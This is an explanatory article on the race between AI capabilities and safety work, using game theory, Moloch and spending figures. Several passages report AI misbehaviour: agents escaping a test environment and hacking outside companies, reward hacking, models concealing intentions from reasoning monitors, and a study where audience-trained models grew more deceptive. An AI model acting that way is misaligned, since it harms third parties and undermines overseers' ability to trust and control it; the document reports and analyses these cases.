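# The choice between AI capabilities and AI safety as a race dilemma

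## The choice each developer faces

Companies that build advanced AI divide their money, computing power and staff between making systems more capable and making them safe, so a developer that does more safety work usually finishes later. When finishing first brings much larger rewards than finishing second, each developer has a reason to do less safety work than the developers would choose together. Researchers study this race dilemma with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Some writers on AI call it "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

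OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this choice in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Early evidence also suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have hacking skills that OpenAI's rules class as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and widened its automated monitoring, which uses about 20 chip-hours for every 100 that a monitored model runs.

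Using those 20 chip-hours gives the developer a chance to catch a model stealing data or attacking a network before the damage spreads. Other safety spending goes to alignment, the work of making a system behave as its developers intend, and to security measures that limit what the system can reach. It can also give developers more time. Dario Amodei, who heads OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

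AI developers spend their capabilities budgets largely on experiments. The research group Epoch AI found that final training runs, which produce the finished model, took only a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. A company at the frontier has many plausible ideas and needs computing power to find out which of them work at scale. It could therefore use its next batch of chips to test another idea for a stronger model or to monitor its existing models.

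A developer that slows its capabilities research need not leave its chips idle, since it might use them to serve paying customers as well as for safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustrative split in which capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's computing power when nobody slows down. Under an agreement to slow down, capabilities research takes 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent.

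Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about $9.7 billion in total expenses for all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their computing power, and it includes a snapshot of the company's own. In one week of July 2026, 6 percent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development went to safety work, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reported. Of the computing used for work led by AI agents, 12 percent went to safety. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model, so it may well make up more than 6 percent of the company's research and development effort.

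### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, are racing to build the same system. The first to finish wins a prize worth 100 units, and they split it if they tie. Each developer chooses one of two paths without seeing the other's choice. The capabilities path takes 10 months. The safety path takes 15, because it includes testing, alignment research and safeguards. If the winner took the capabilities path, there is a 40 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. Winning by the safety path carries no such risk.

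If both take the safe path, they tie in month 15 and split the prize, 50 each.

If A goes fast and B goes safe, A finishes five months ahead and wins everything unless a disaster follows. The chance of avoiding disaster is 60 percent, so A's average payoff is 0.6 × 100 = 60. B gets 0 either way. If the roles are reversed, B gets 60 on average and A gets 0.

If both go fast, they tie in month 10. They again have a 60 percent chance of getting the prize, which they would split evenly, so each has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 50 = 30.

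| | B goes safe | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes safe** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A goes fast** | A 60, B 0 | A 30, B 30 |

A's *best reply* to a choice by B is the option that gives A the most. If B goes safe, A gets 50 by going safe and 60 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going safe and 30 by going fast. Fast is the best reply in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 30 each, though each would have got 50 if both had gone safe.

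If both developers go fast, they tie, just as they do when both go safe. They finish five months earlier, which does not increase the prize, and they face a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

Both developers going fast is still a *Nash equilibrium*, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes as a set of choices in which no player can benefit from changing strategy alone. A developer that switches to safe drops from 30 to 0, so neither switches. The other outcomes are unstable. When both are safe, either developer can move up from 50 to 60 by going fast, and when only one has gone fast, the other can move up from 0 to 30 by joining it. An unenforced agreement to go safe does not help much, because each developer still gains 10 by breaking it if the other keeps it.

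A game with this structure is called a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story in which the police offer two prisoners leniency for informing on each other. Each player does better by defecting (here, going fast) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Theorists write the four payoffs as T for the temptation to defect alone, R for the reward for mutual cooperation, P for the punishment for mutual defection and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and in the example 60 > 50 > 30 > 0.

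The middle inequality, that two safe players do better than two unsafe ones, is easy to overlook. It does not hold within a single round of the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Unsafe play is the best reply in every round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each while two safe players earn only 1. Taken alone, such a round is a game called Deadlock. The dilemma appears only after adding the risk of disaster that unsafe play builds up over the whole race. Once that risk can exceed about 13 percent, two players who stay safe do better than two who play unsafe.

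In a *stag hunt*, by contrast, each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects, so the outcome depends on whether the players trust each other. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Axios called the AI slowdown a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because any lab or country that slows alone risks defeat, but that risk exists in both games. A developer that was sure its rivals had slowed would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt.

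Each developer counts only its own gains and losses. If both are on the safe path and A switches to fast, A gains 10 and B loses 50. B's loss is an *externality*, a loss that A's action causes someone else and that plays no part in A's decision. The public may bear a far larger one. In this example, the developers lose only their prize in a disaster, and the table has no entry for people outside the race, who would face a 40 percent chance of that disaster.

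The 40 percent is a one-time chance of disaster for the whole fast path. Models of a race over time instead use a *hazard*, the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A hazard of about 5 percent a month gives the same total risk over the ten months of the fast path, since the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.6. The monthly rate matters when developers can change speed partway, because one that slows down in month six can still avoid the risk of the remaining months.

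### Teams, companies, funders and states

A and B are companies in the example, but the choice also comes up inside a company and well above it.

Teams inside a company compete for the same chips. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team never got close to that amount. It received a regular allocation that the company reassessed every quarter, and according to one source, nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20 percent or 5 percent a year for four years. A safety team in that position has to ask for resources, and the company decides what to give it based on its view of the race.

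Executives' statements show that AI companies fear being the only one to take the safe path. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind said that he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that each of these statements was conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms that outsiders could verify. No company committed to going first, which would risk the payoff of 0 in the table.

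Companies sometimes take a smaller step alone. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company that wants to lead by example can do more to pull its rivals toward better practice if it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

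Funders affect how long each path takes, though they don't compete in the race themselves. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's affiliated non-profit, has committed to investing at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created for independent research, has more than £27 million ($34 million) and typically gives a project between £50,000 and £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. The fund's total is about a third of one percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Other investment adds pressure to race. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, UA.News reported, and the company must stay near the frontier to repay that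 money. In the example, funding that cut the safe path from 15 months to 11 would change nothing in the table, because the first developer to finish would still take everything.

A state that leads in AI gains power over other states as well as profit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's: U = m₁ − ψm₂, where ψ is greater than zero and measures the strength of the rivalry. If ψ is 1 and both countries have a capability of 10, each has a security of 0. If one then pauses while the other advances to 15, the paused country's security falls to −5, even though its own capability is still 10. The paper assumes that alignment work slows the growth of capability, and concludes that each country will therefore cut this work toward the lowest level it can tolerate, below what would be best for the two together.

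Some leaders already talk in these terms. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". An agreement among companies can therefore leave the same problem unsolved between countries. An American law that slowed every American company equally would remove their reason to race each other, but the United States and China would still face the choice shown in the table.

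### What the example leaves out

The two-developer race is far simpler than any real one, partly because there are more than two developers; the Future of Life Institute graded nine. If nine companies in the example all chose safety, each would get about 11, while a single defector would get 60. With two companies, a defector would get 60 instead of 50, so the example understates how hard it would be to keep a larger group cooperating.

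A and B also choose only once, between two fixed speeds. Real developers revisit the decision repeatedly, as OpenAI did in August. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every date, anywhere from a full pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Each firm can respond to its rival's past choices, which A and B cannot do.

The example assumes a 40 percent risk of disaster, but nobody knows the real figure, and two developers who disagree about it may be playing different games. Amodei objects more generally to assigning AI a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build the system. The example partly addresses this objection by making the risk depend on the path taken, but it allows only two levels of care and assumes the higher one removes all risk.

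In the table, a developer scores 0 if it loses the race to a rival and also 0 if there is a disaster. Most people would much rather lose the race, and a table that scored disaster lower than losing could describe a different game.

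## Why the capabilities path is shorter, and why it looks shorter

In the two-developer example, safety work added five months to a ten-month project. A system's *safety tax*, or alignment tax, is the time, money or performance that a developer gives up to make it safe. Some formal models of the race simplify the tax to a number of extra rounds. In a real company, the tax starts with steps that a careless developer would skip.

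### Where the time goes

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model when it needed more time to meet its standards, and it acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

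Safety measures also slow research. After its agents escaped their test environment in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. In mid-August a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment experiments, so the new rules had evidently delayed some safety research as well.

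Safety work also takes people away from building models. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic first moved dozens of engineers to safety and security, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. A larger group followed, including senior technical leaders. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also set up restricted computing clusters to stop thieves from copying its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

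Buying more chips doesn't end the competition for them, because rivals buy more too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. By the end of 2025 it had the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, while Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. If OpenAI had set aside a tenth of its chips for safety and Google DeepMind none, OpenAI would have had slightly fewer left for everything else. These are central estimates with wide margins of error, but they show how little a leading company can set aside before it loses its lead in hardware.

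Capabilities research also speeds itself up, since AI systems now do part of it. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September 2026. That ratio measures how much agents work, not how much sooner the next model arrives. But Amodei wrote in the same month that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

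The safety tax rises when AI speeds up research but not testing. Suppose a project needs 16 months of capabilities research at today's speed, followed by three months of testing by human experts. The testing adds 19 percent to the schedule. Now suppose that AI makes the research 10 percent faster every month. The research then takes about 10 months, but the experts still need three, so testing adds 30 percent. A rival that skips the testing also gains a larger lead, because in those three months it does as much research as it could have done in eight and a half months at the original speed.

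Anthropic has slowed this process slightly. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

AI can also speed up safety work. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, and Anthropic uses its model Claude to help replace outside software that its systems depend on. If AI shortened every kind of safety work as much as it shortens capabilities research, the three months of testing would shrink along with the rest of the schedule. For that to happen, people would have to judge whether an AI's safety work is good, which is often harder than judging which of two models is stronger.

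### Progress that is easy to measure

In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Anyone could see from these results that the company had advanced. Managers and investors can also track progress from month to month through benchmark scores and revenue. Developers can use the same measures to judge roughly how far their rivals have got, which can change how hard they race.

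Successful safety work leaves much less to see, because its result is a theft, attack or loss of control that never happens. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed judging AI the way people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and how long they have gone without a crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

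That standard works well for airlines because they fly so often, but an AI company releases only a few major models a year. Suppose a careless release has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a careful one has none. An observer learns almost nothing from one release without a disaster, since a careless company would have the same result 95 percent of the time. After ten releases, it would still have a clean record about 60 percent of the time.

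*Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains the imbalance more generally. It deals with companies that put AI agents to work, but much of its argument also applies to the companies that build them. It compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person check the result:

*cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))*

*cost to verify = w × t / S*

In the first formula, H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is the company's private knowledge. In the second, w is the wage of the expert who checks the work, t is the time until the truth about the result is known, and S is the expert's experience. Computing power appears only in the first formula, so doubling it halves the cost of automating a task but does not change the cost of checking it.

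For example, take an expert with a wage of $1,000 a day and an experience score of 10. If a mistake shows up within a day, checking costs $100. If it takes a year to show up, checking costs $36,500. The model includes the cost of waiting, even if the expert isn't working the whole time, because someone bears the risk of an undetected mistake until it shows up. A company willing to spend $5,000 on checking would check only the first result, but competition might push it to use the second anyway. The paper defines the *measurability gap* as the difference between the share of tasks that AI can affordably do and the share that people can affordably check, and predicts that this gap will widen as computing power grows.

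Inside an AI company, a coding benchmark produces a score soon after the test ends. Safety researchers may have to wait until a model is much more capable than the people checking it to find out whether it stays honest at that level. At the end of a quarter, a manager is likely to have a score for the capabilities work but only an argument for the safety work. OpenAI reviewed its Superalignment team's computing power every quarter, which would have favored research that produced results within three months.

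A company could try to lower the cost of checking by having AI do it. The paper warns that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, which would give people false confidence. OpenAI's monitoring system faces this problem because staff make the final decision only about activity that its automated stages have flagged. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff receive an urgent alert. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

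The gap could also narrow. The paper recommends tools that condense an agent's behavior into signals an expert can read quickly, without waiting for the consequences. Such tools would shorten t, and research on building them is itself safety work.

### An unknown finishing line

A developer working on capabilities can set a target, such as a benchmark score, and know when it has reached it, but nobody can yet define an equivalent target for safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Axios reported both statements.

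Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should give a lab enough time to meet a safety standard instead of imposing a fixed delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). This makes sense if the aim is a safe system, but someone has to set the standard and test whether a model meets it.

Existing tests can miss important behavior. In mid-2026, OpenAI gave some staff limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and they saw it behave in unwanted ways that the company's deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on this behavior, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Before the trial, the company could not have known how much safety work remained, because it did not know about the problem.

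Even a good test result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. The company's earlier research found that this monitoring misses some misbehavior and can cause a model to hide its intentions, as The Next Web reported. Fewer alerts may therefore mean that the model has become safer or that it has become better at concealment.

In the example, the safety path was known to take 15 months. A real safety team that asks for more time usually can't promise to finish by a particular date, while a capabilities team can at least point to a trend. This uncertainty makes the safety path look longer than it might be. It can also make the path look shorter, if a company assumes the safety work will be done when its planned tests are.

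Comparing 10 months with 15 is also misleading because the two paths produce different results. At month 10, the developer on the capabilities path has a powerful system with a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. A developer that wants the system to be safe as well still has work to do.

A developer could try to do the safety work afterwards, with the stronger system available to study and to help. This has some merit. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about those dangers. He thinks extra time has become valuable because researchers can learn an enormous amount from today's models.

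A model can do harm before anyone releases it. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems were still being tested. Postponing safety work until the system is finished therefore works only if the system is harmless until then or the developer can contain it. Some safety work also loses value if it comes late. For example, better security cannot recover model weights that someone has already stolen.

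### Private gains and shared benefits

A developer keeps much of the gain from moving faster, while a safer system also protects many people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the same split among companies that deploy unchecked agents, which keep the profits and leave much of the risk of disaster to society. The paper proposes making companies legally liable for the harm so that they have to take it into account.

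A developer that finds a more efficient way to train models has good reason to keep the method secret. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into secure computing clusters, partly to protect such secrets. But when a developer finds a better way to make models safe, the world gains most if other developers copy it, and Amodei counts on this when he argues that published safety methods can spread through the industry. Rivals then get the benefit without having spent time on the research. The developer still gains from having safer rivals, since it would suffer from their disasters too, but it paid for all of the research and receives only part of the benefit.

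### How much goes to safety

American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That is about 8,400 times the size of the Alignment Project's fund for independent safety research. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the fund is only one source of safety money and companies pay for their own safety research partly out of private investment. But even the OpenAI Foundation's entire $1 billion commitment, if spent on safety, would equal only about a third of one percent of that investment. Public money has not filled the gap either. From 2013 to 2024 the United States put about $20.4 billion of public money into AI contracts and grants of every kind, roughly a fourteenth of private investment in 2025 alone.

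Safety's share is larger when measured by staff. The research firm Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or a little over 3 percent, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, so it probably missed some people. It also defined safety staff broadly, counting fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the numbers were too low, but none supplied its own.

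Anthropic objected that safety is part of all its main teams' work. This makes any count difficult, since an engineer who makes a model more reliable may be doing both safety and product work. But the more than 100 employees Anthropic reassigned in November would still be a large addition to the 119 safety staff Glass.ai found there, even if the true number of safety staff was two or three times as high.

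Companies have given their most precise figures for computing power, though Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of its research and development computing and OpenAI's 20 percent is an addition to whatever computing it monitors. The Next Web noted that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the extra computing would equal 2 percent of the total, and if it monitored half, 10 percent. The amount also varies a great deal between workloads. OpenAI's figure directly measures one part of the safety tax, the computing needed to monitor a model, but leaves out any performance a model may lose when its developer trains it to be safe.

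OpenAI never met its earlier promise to give the Superalignment team 20 percent of its compute. Fortune found that the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. They disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as committing at least 20 percent of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. That promise is much easier to keep than one made to a single team, because company-wide safety efforts could include filtering harmful content and testing products before release.

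Publication counts are another rough measure. A Georgetown University study found that safety made up only 2 percent of AI research worldwide, as Semafor reported in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The share was 5 percent for American papers from 2017 to 2021 and 1 percent for Chinese research. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, but those years came before most of the current boom.

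*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers a later period. It used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by topic. Through 2025, the share about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The study points out that Anthropic might have kept doing as much safety research while publishing more about its products. A blog post about a new feature also counts as much as one reporting a year of research, so the trends are weak evidence of how the labs spent their money.

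A delay does more harm to a developer's position in the race when its rivals are close behind. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months, according to figures from Amodei that Mathur reported. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival but at most about a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. A delay that leaves a company well ahead of Chinese developers may therefore still let an American rival overtake it.

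### When safety work pays for itself

The safety tax can also be negative, because some safety work helps a developer compete more than it holds the developer back. A developer that cared only about winning would still do that work.

Making models do what users ask is the clearest case. OpenAI trains its models against reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. A coding agent that learns to fool its tests will give customers broken software, so reducing this behavior makes the product better as well as safer. The model that OpenAI paused in mid-2026 is another example. Its persistence on long tasks made it useful but also gave it more chances to do something unwanted. The new tests and safeguards took time, but they let staff use it again.

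Security is often commercially useful too. A company that protects its weights from criminals and hostile governments also protects them from competitors, and Anthropic's restricted clusters serve both purposes.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that this kind of overlap will grow. As AI makes work cheap to produce, the ability to guarantee that the work is right will be the scarce and valuable thing, so companies that invest in checking their agents should gain an advantage. In support, the paper points out that the first AI products to spread widely, such as chatbots and image generators, had output that people could check in seconds. That shows that people value results they can trust, but it's weaker evidence that they will pay for expensive checks on long, complicated tasks.

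A reputation for safety can also help a company hire. Amodei reports that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this process a "race to the top".

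This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he does not put a number on the effect. His account is still plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small group of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. But a company would gain few recruits or customers from safeguards it keeps secret, or from work whose value outsiders can't judge.

Amodei also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The tax was greater than zero for at least those decisions. Scripps News reported that he described the recent setbacks in launching models as "costly delays."

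The safety work with the weakest commercial case includes monitoring models during internal research, waiting before using a new model to build the next one, and studying how to control systems that don't exist yet. Customers don't see most of this work, and it delays the products they would pay for. OpenAI is paying for its new monitoring itself instead of billing customers, although it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030.

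## Moloch: how competition removes safety that everyone wants

A developer can save money by dropping safety work that its customers never see. Its rivals then have to drop theirs or fall behind, and once all of them have dropped it, none is further ahead than before. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes this process in general terms, with examples from fish farming to cancer.

The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch is a monster made of modern civilization, with armies for fingers and windows for eyes. In the older story, the people of Carthage sacrificed their children to the god Moloch in exchange for victory in war. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it. He doesn't believe in a demon, but he finds the image useful because it makes people notice how little the system resembles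 a person who could decide to stop.

To show that a system can last without a single supporter, he imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule or speaks out against it. Every citizen hates the rules but obeys them because the others would kill anyone who didn't.

### The fish farmers

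Alexander's most detailed example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. In clean water each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1, so none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If all the farmers install one, they each earn $700.

Then a farmer named Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, which leaves him with $999 while everyone else gets $699. The others notice and start to copy him.

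| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Once 300 farmers have switched off their filters, each of them earns $700 a month, the same as when everybody filtered. Once 400 have, Steve earns $600, less than when he started, and wants everyone to filter again. He still won't go first, because turning his own filter back on would cut his profit to $301. When no filters are left running, each farmer earns nothing, and a farmer who turned one back on alone would lose $299 a month.

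Steve proposes a pact to keep the filters on, and everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999. The others see his profits and begin to leave the pact. Switching off a filter is like taking the fast path in the two-developer example: whoever does it is better off regardless of what the others do, but everyone loses if everyone does it. Each farmer who switches off a filter gains $299, while the other 999 farmers lose $1 each, or $999 in total.

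Alexander calls situations like this *multipolar traps*. People competing for one thing find that they can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, and they are all worse off. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch* gives an example from American schools. A school system that moves the start of its year from late to early August gives its students more time to prepare for the year-end tests. If every school does the same, none gains an advantage, and families lose their August vacations.

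### Choice and selection

On the lake, Steve pollutes and the others follow. A farmer who keeps a filter running among 400 polluters still makes $300 a month and stays in business. But Alexander's general principle describes a different mechanism. He writes of people who refuse the sacrifice, "Those who don't take it die out." For example, his sweatshop owner might like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise his prices, and cheaper rivals would drive him into bankruptcy.

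*Moloch*, Ruby and Ravid's entry in the AI Alignment Forum wiki, also combines individual choice and selection. It defines the trap as a bad Nash equilibrium. In its example, scientists spend more and more time on grant applications just to keep up with each other. A scientist who stopped would soon lose their place to one who hadn't, so selection reinforces the choice to keep applying.

Selection can make an industry less careful even if no company changes its approach to safety. Suppose two AI companies start out the same size. The careful one pays for safety work and grows by 50 percent a year, while the careless one doubles every year. After five years, the careful company is 7.6 times its original size and the careless one is 32 times, so the careful company's share of their combined size has fallen from half to 19 percent.

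If choice is the main mechanism, a cautious AI company races because of what it expects its rivals to do. A binding agreement or a law with penalties can change its decision, and until then it can refuse to race and accept the consequences. If selection is the main mechanism, refusing may only remove the company from the race. Its investors fund someone else, its researchers leave, and the companies that held back least remain. A cautious company can use this argument to justify keeping up with careless ones, but it then has to do much of what they do.

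Replacing a leading AI developer takes years and many billions of dollars, so in a short race most of the damage would probably come from existing companies' choices rather than from selection between companies. Selection inside a company can be quicker, since a board can replace a chief executive in a day. Companies also copy each other, as Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* points out in objecting to the comparison with evolution. Organisms mostly adapt over generations, but a company can anticipate trouble and adopt a rival's methods at once. Such copying could spread corner-cutting as quickly as good safety practices.

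### What holds the process back

Alexander gives four reasons why things haven't already got much worse: excess resources, physical limits, utility maximization and coordination. He calls only coordination a good reason, because he expects advancing technology to erode the other three.

Excess resources let people spend on things that don't help them compete, such as art or philosophy. An AI developer with a long lead or large profits can likewise use some of that surplus for safety, and Anthropic used some of its lead on a six-week postponement. Alexander expects surpluses to disappear once new competitors can multiply quickly. Computer emulations of people, for example, could copy themselves until they filled all the available hardware. AI agents already reduce developers' surplus somewhat, because a company can use any spare chips to run them on capabilities research.

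Physical limits make some ruthless options inefficient. Alexander gives the example of slavery, where starved and exhausted people produce less, so even a slaveholder with no conscience has a reason to hold back. AI companies have similar reasons for restraint, because tired researchers make mistakes and a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. But AI agents don't get tired, so a company that hands its research to them can keep up a pace its staff couldn't. The need for a working product should last longer than the need for rested researchers, but it protects only the safety work that earns back its cost.

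Competition often rewards giving people what they want, which Alexander calls utility maximization. Companies win by pleasing customers, and politicians win by pleasing voters. This stops working when people can't see what they are getting. Alexander imagines coffee growers who discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes customers sick. Until the customers find out, the growers who use it do better than those who don't. AI customers can't see most safety work either.

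Coordination through governments, professional codes or contracts changes the incentives. But governments compete too, and a country that bans dangerous research is still exposed to countries that allow it. Alexander grants that technology could make coordination easier, but he also expects it to create ways of trading that no government can police. He argues that a superintelligence would hold most of the power, so nobody could make it keep an agreement. If he is right, AI companies can coordinate only while they still control what they build.

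His proposed solution is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that looks after human values and keeps competition in check. For a developer who agrees with him, this makes the race more dangerous. The developer has reason to be careful, because a badly built superintelligence would be the worst trap of all, but also to hurry, because a rival might build one first.

### Training models to win over an audience

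*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how learning to please an audience affects a language model's honesty. It gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three tasks: selling a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news event. For each real product description, biography or news article, a model wrote two competing messages. Twenty people simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then compared the messages and picked one.

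In *rejection fine-tuning*, the researchers trained the model on the message the majority preferred and discarded the other. In *text feedback*, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought of both messages. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. They then used GPT-4o to check messages about 1,024 new items per task for problems.

Models trained with text feedback won between 50.5 and 57.5 percent of their contests against the untrained versions, where 50 percent is a tie. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after this training.

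| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

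Nine of the ten rates rose. Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media nearly tripled, while Llama produced only about three more misleading sales pitches per thousand. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 percent.

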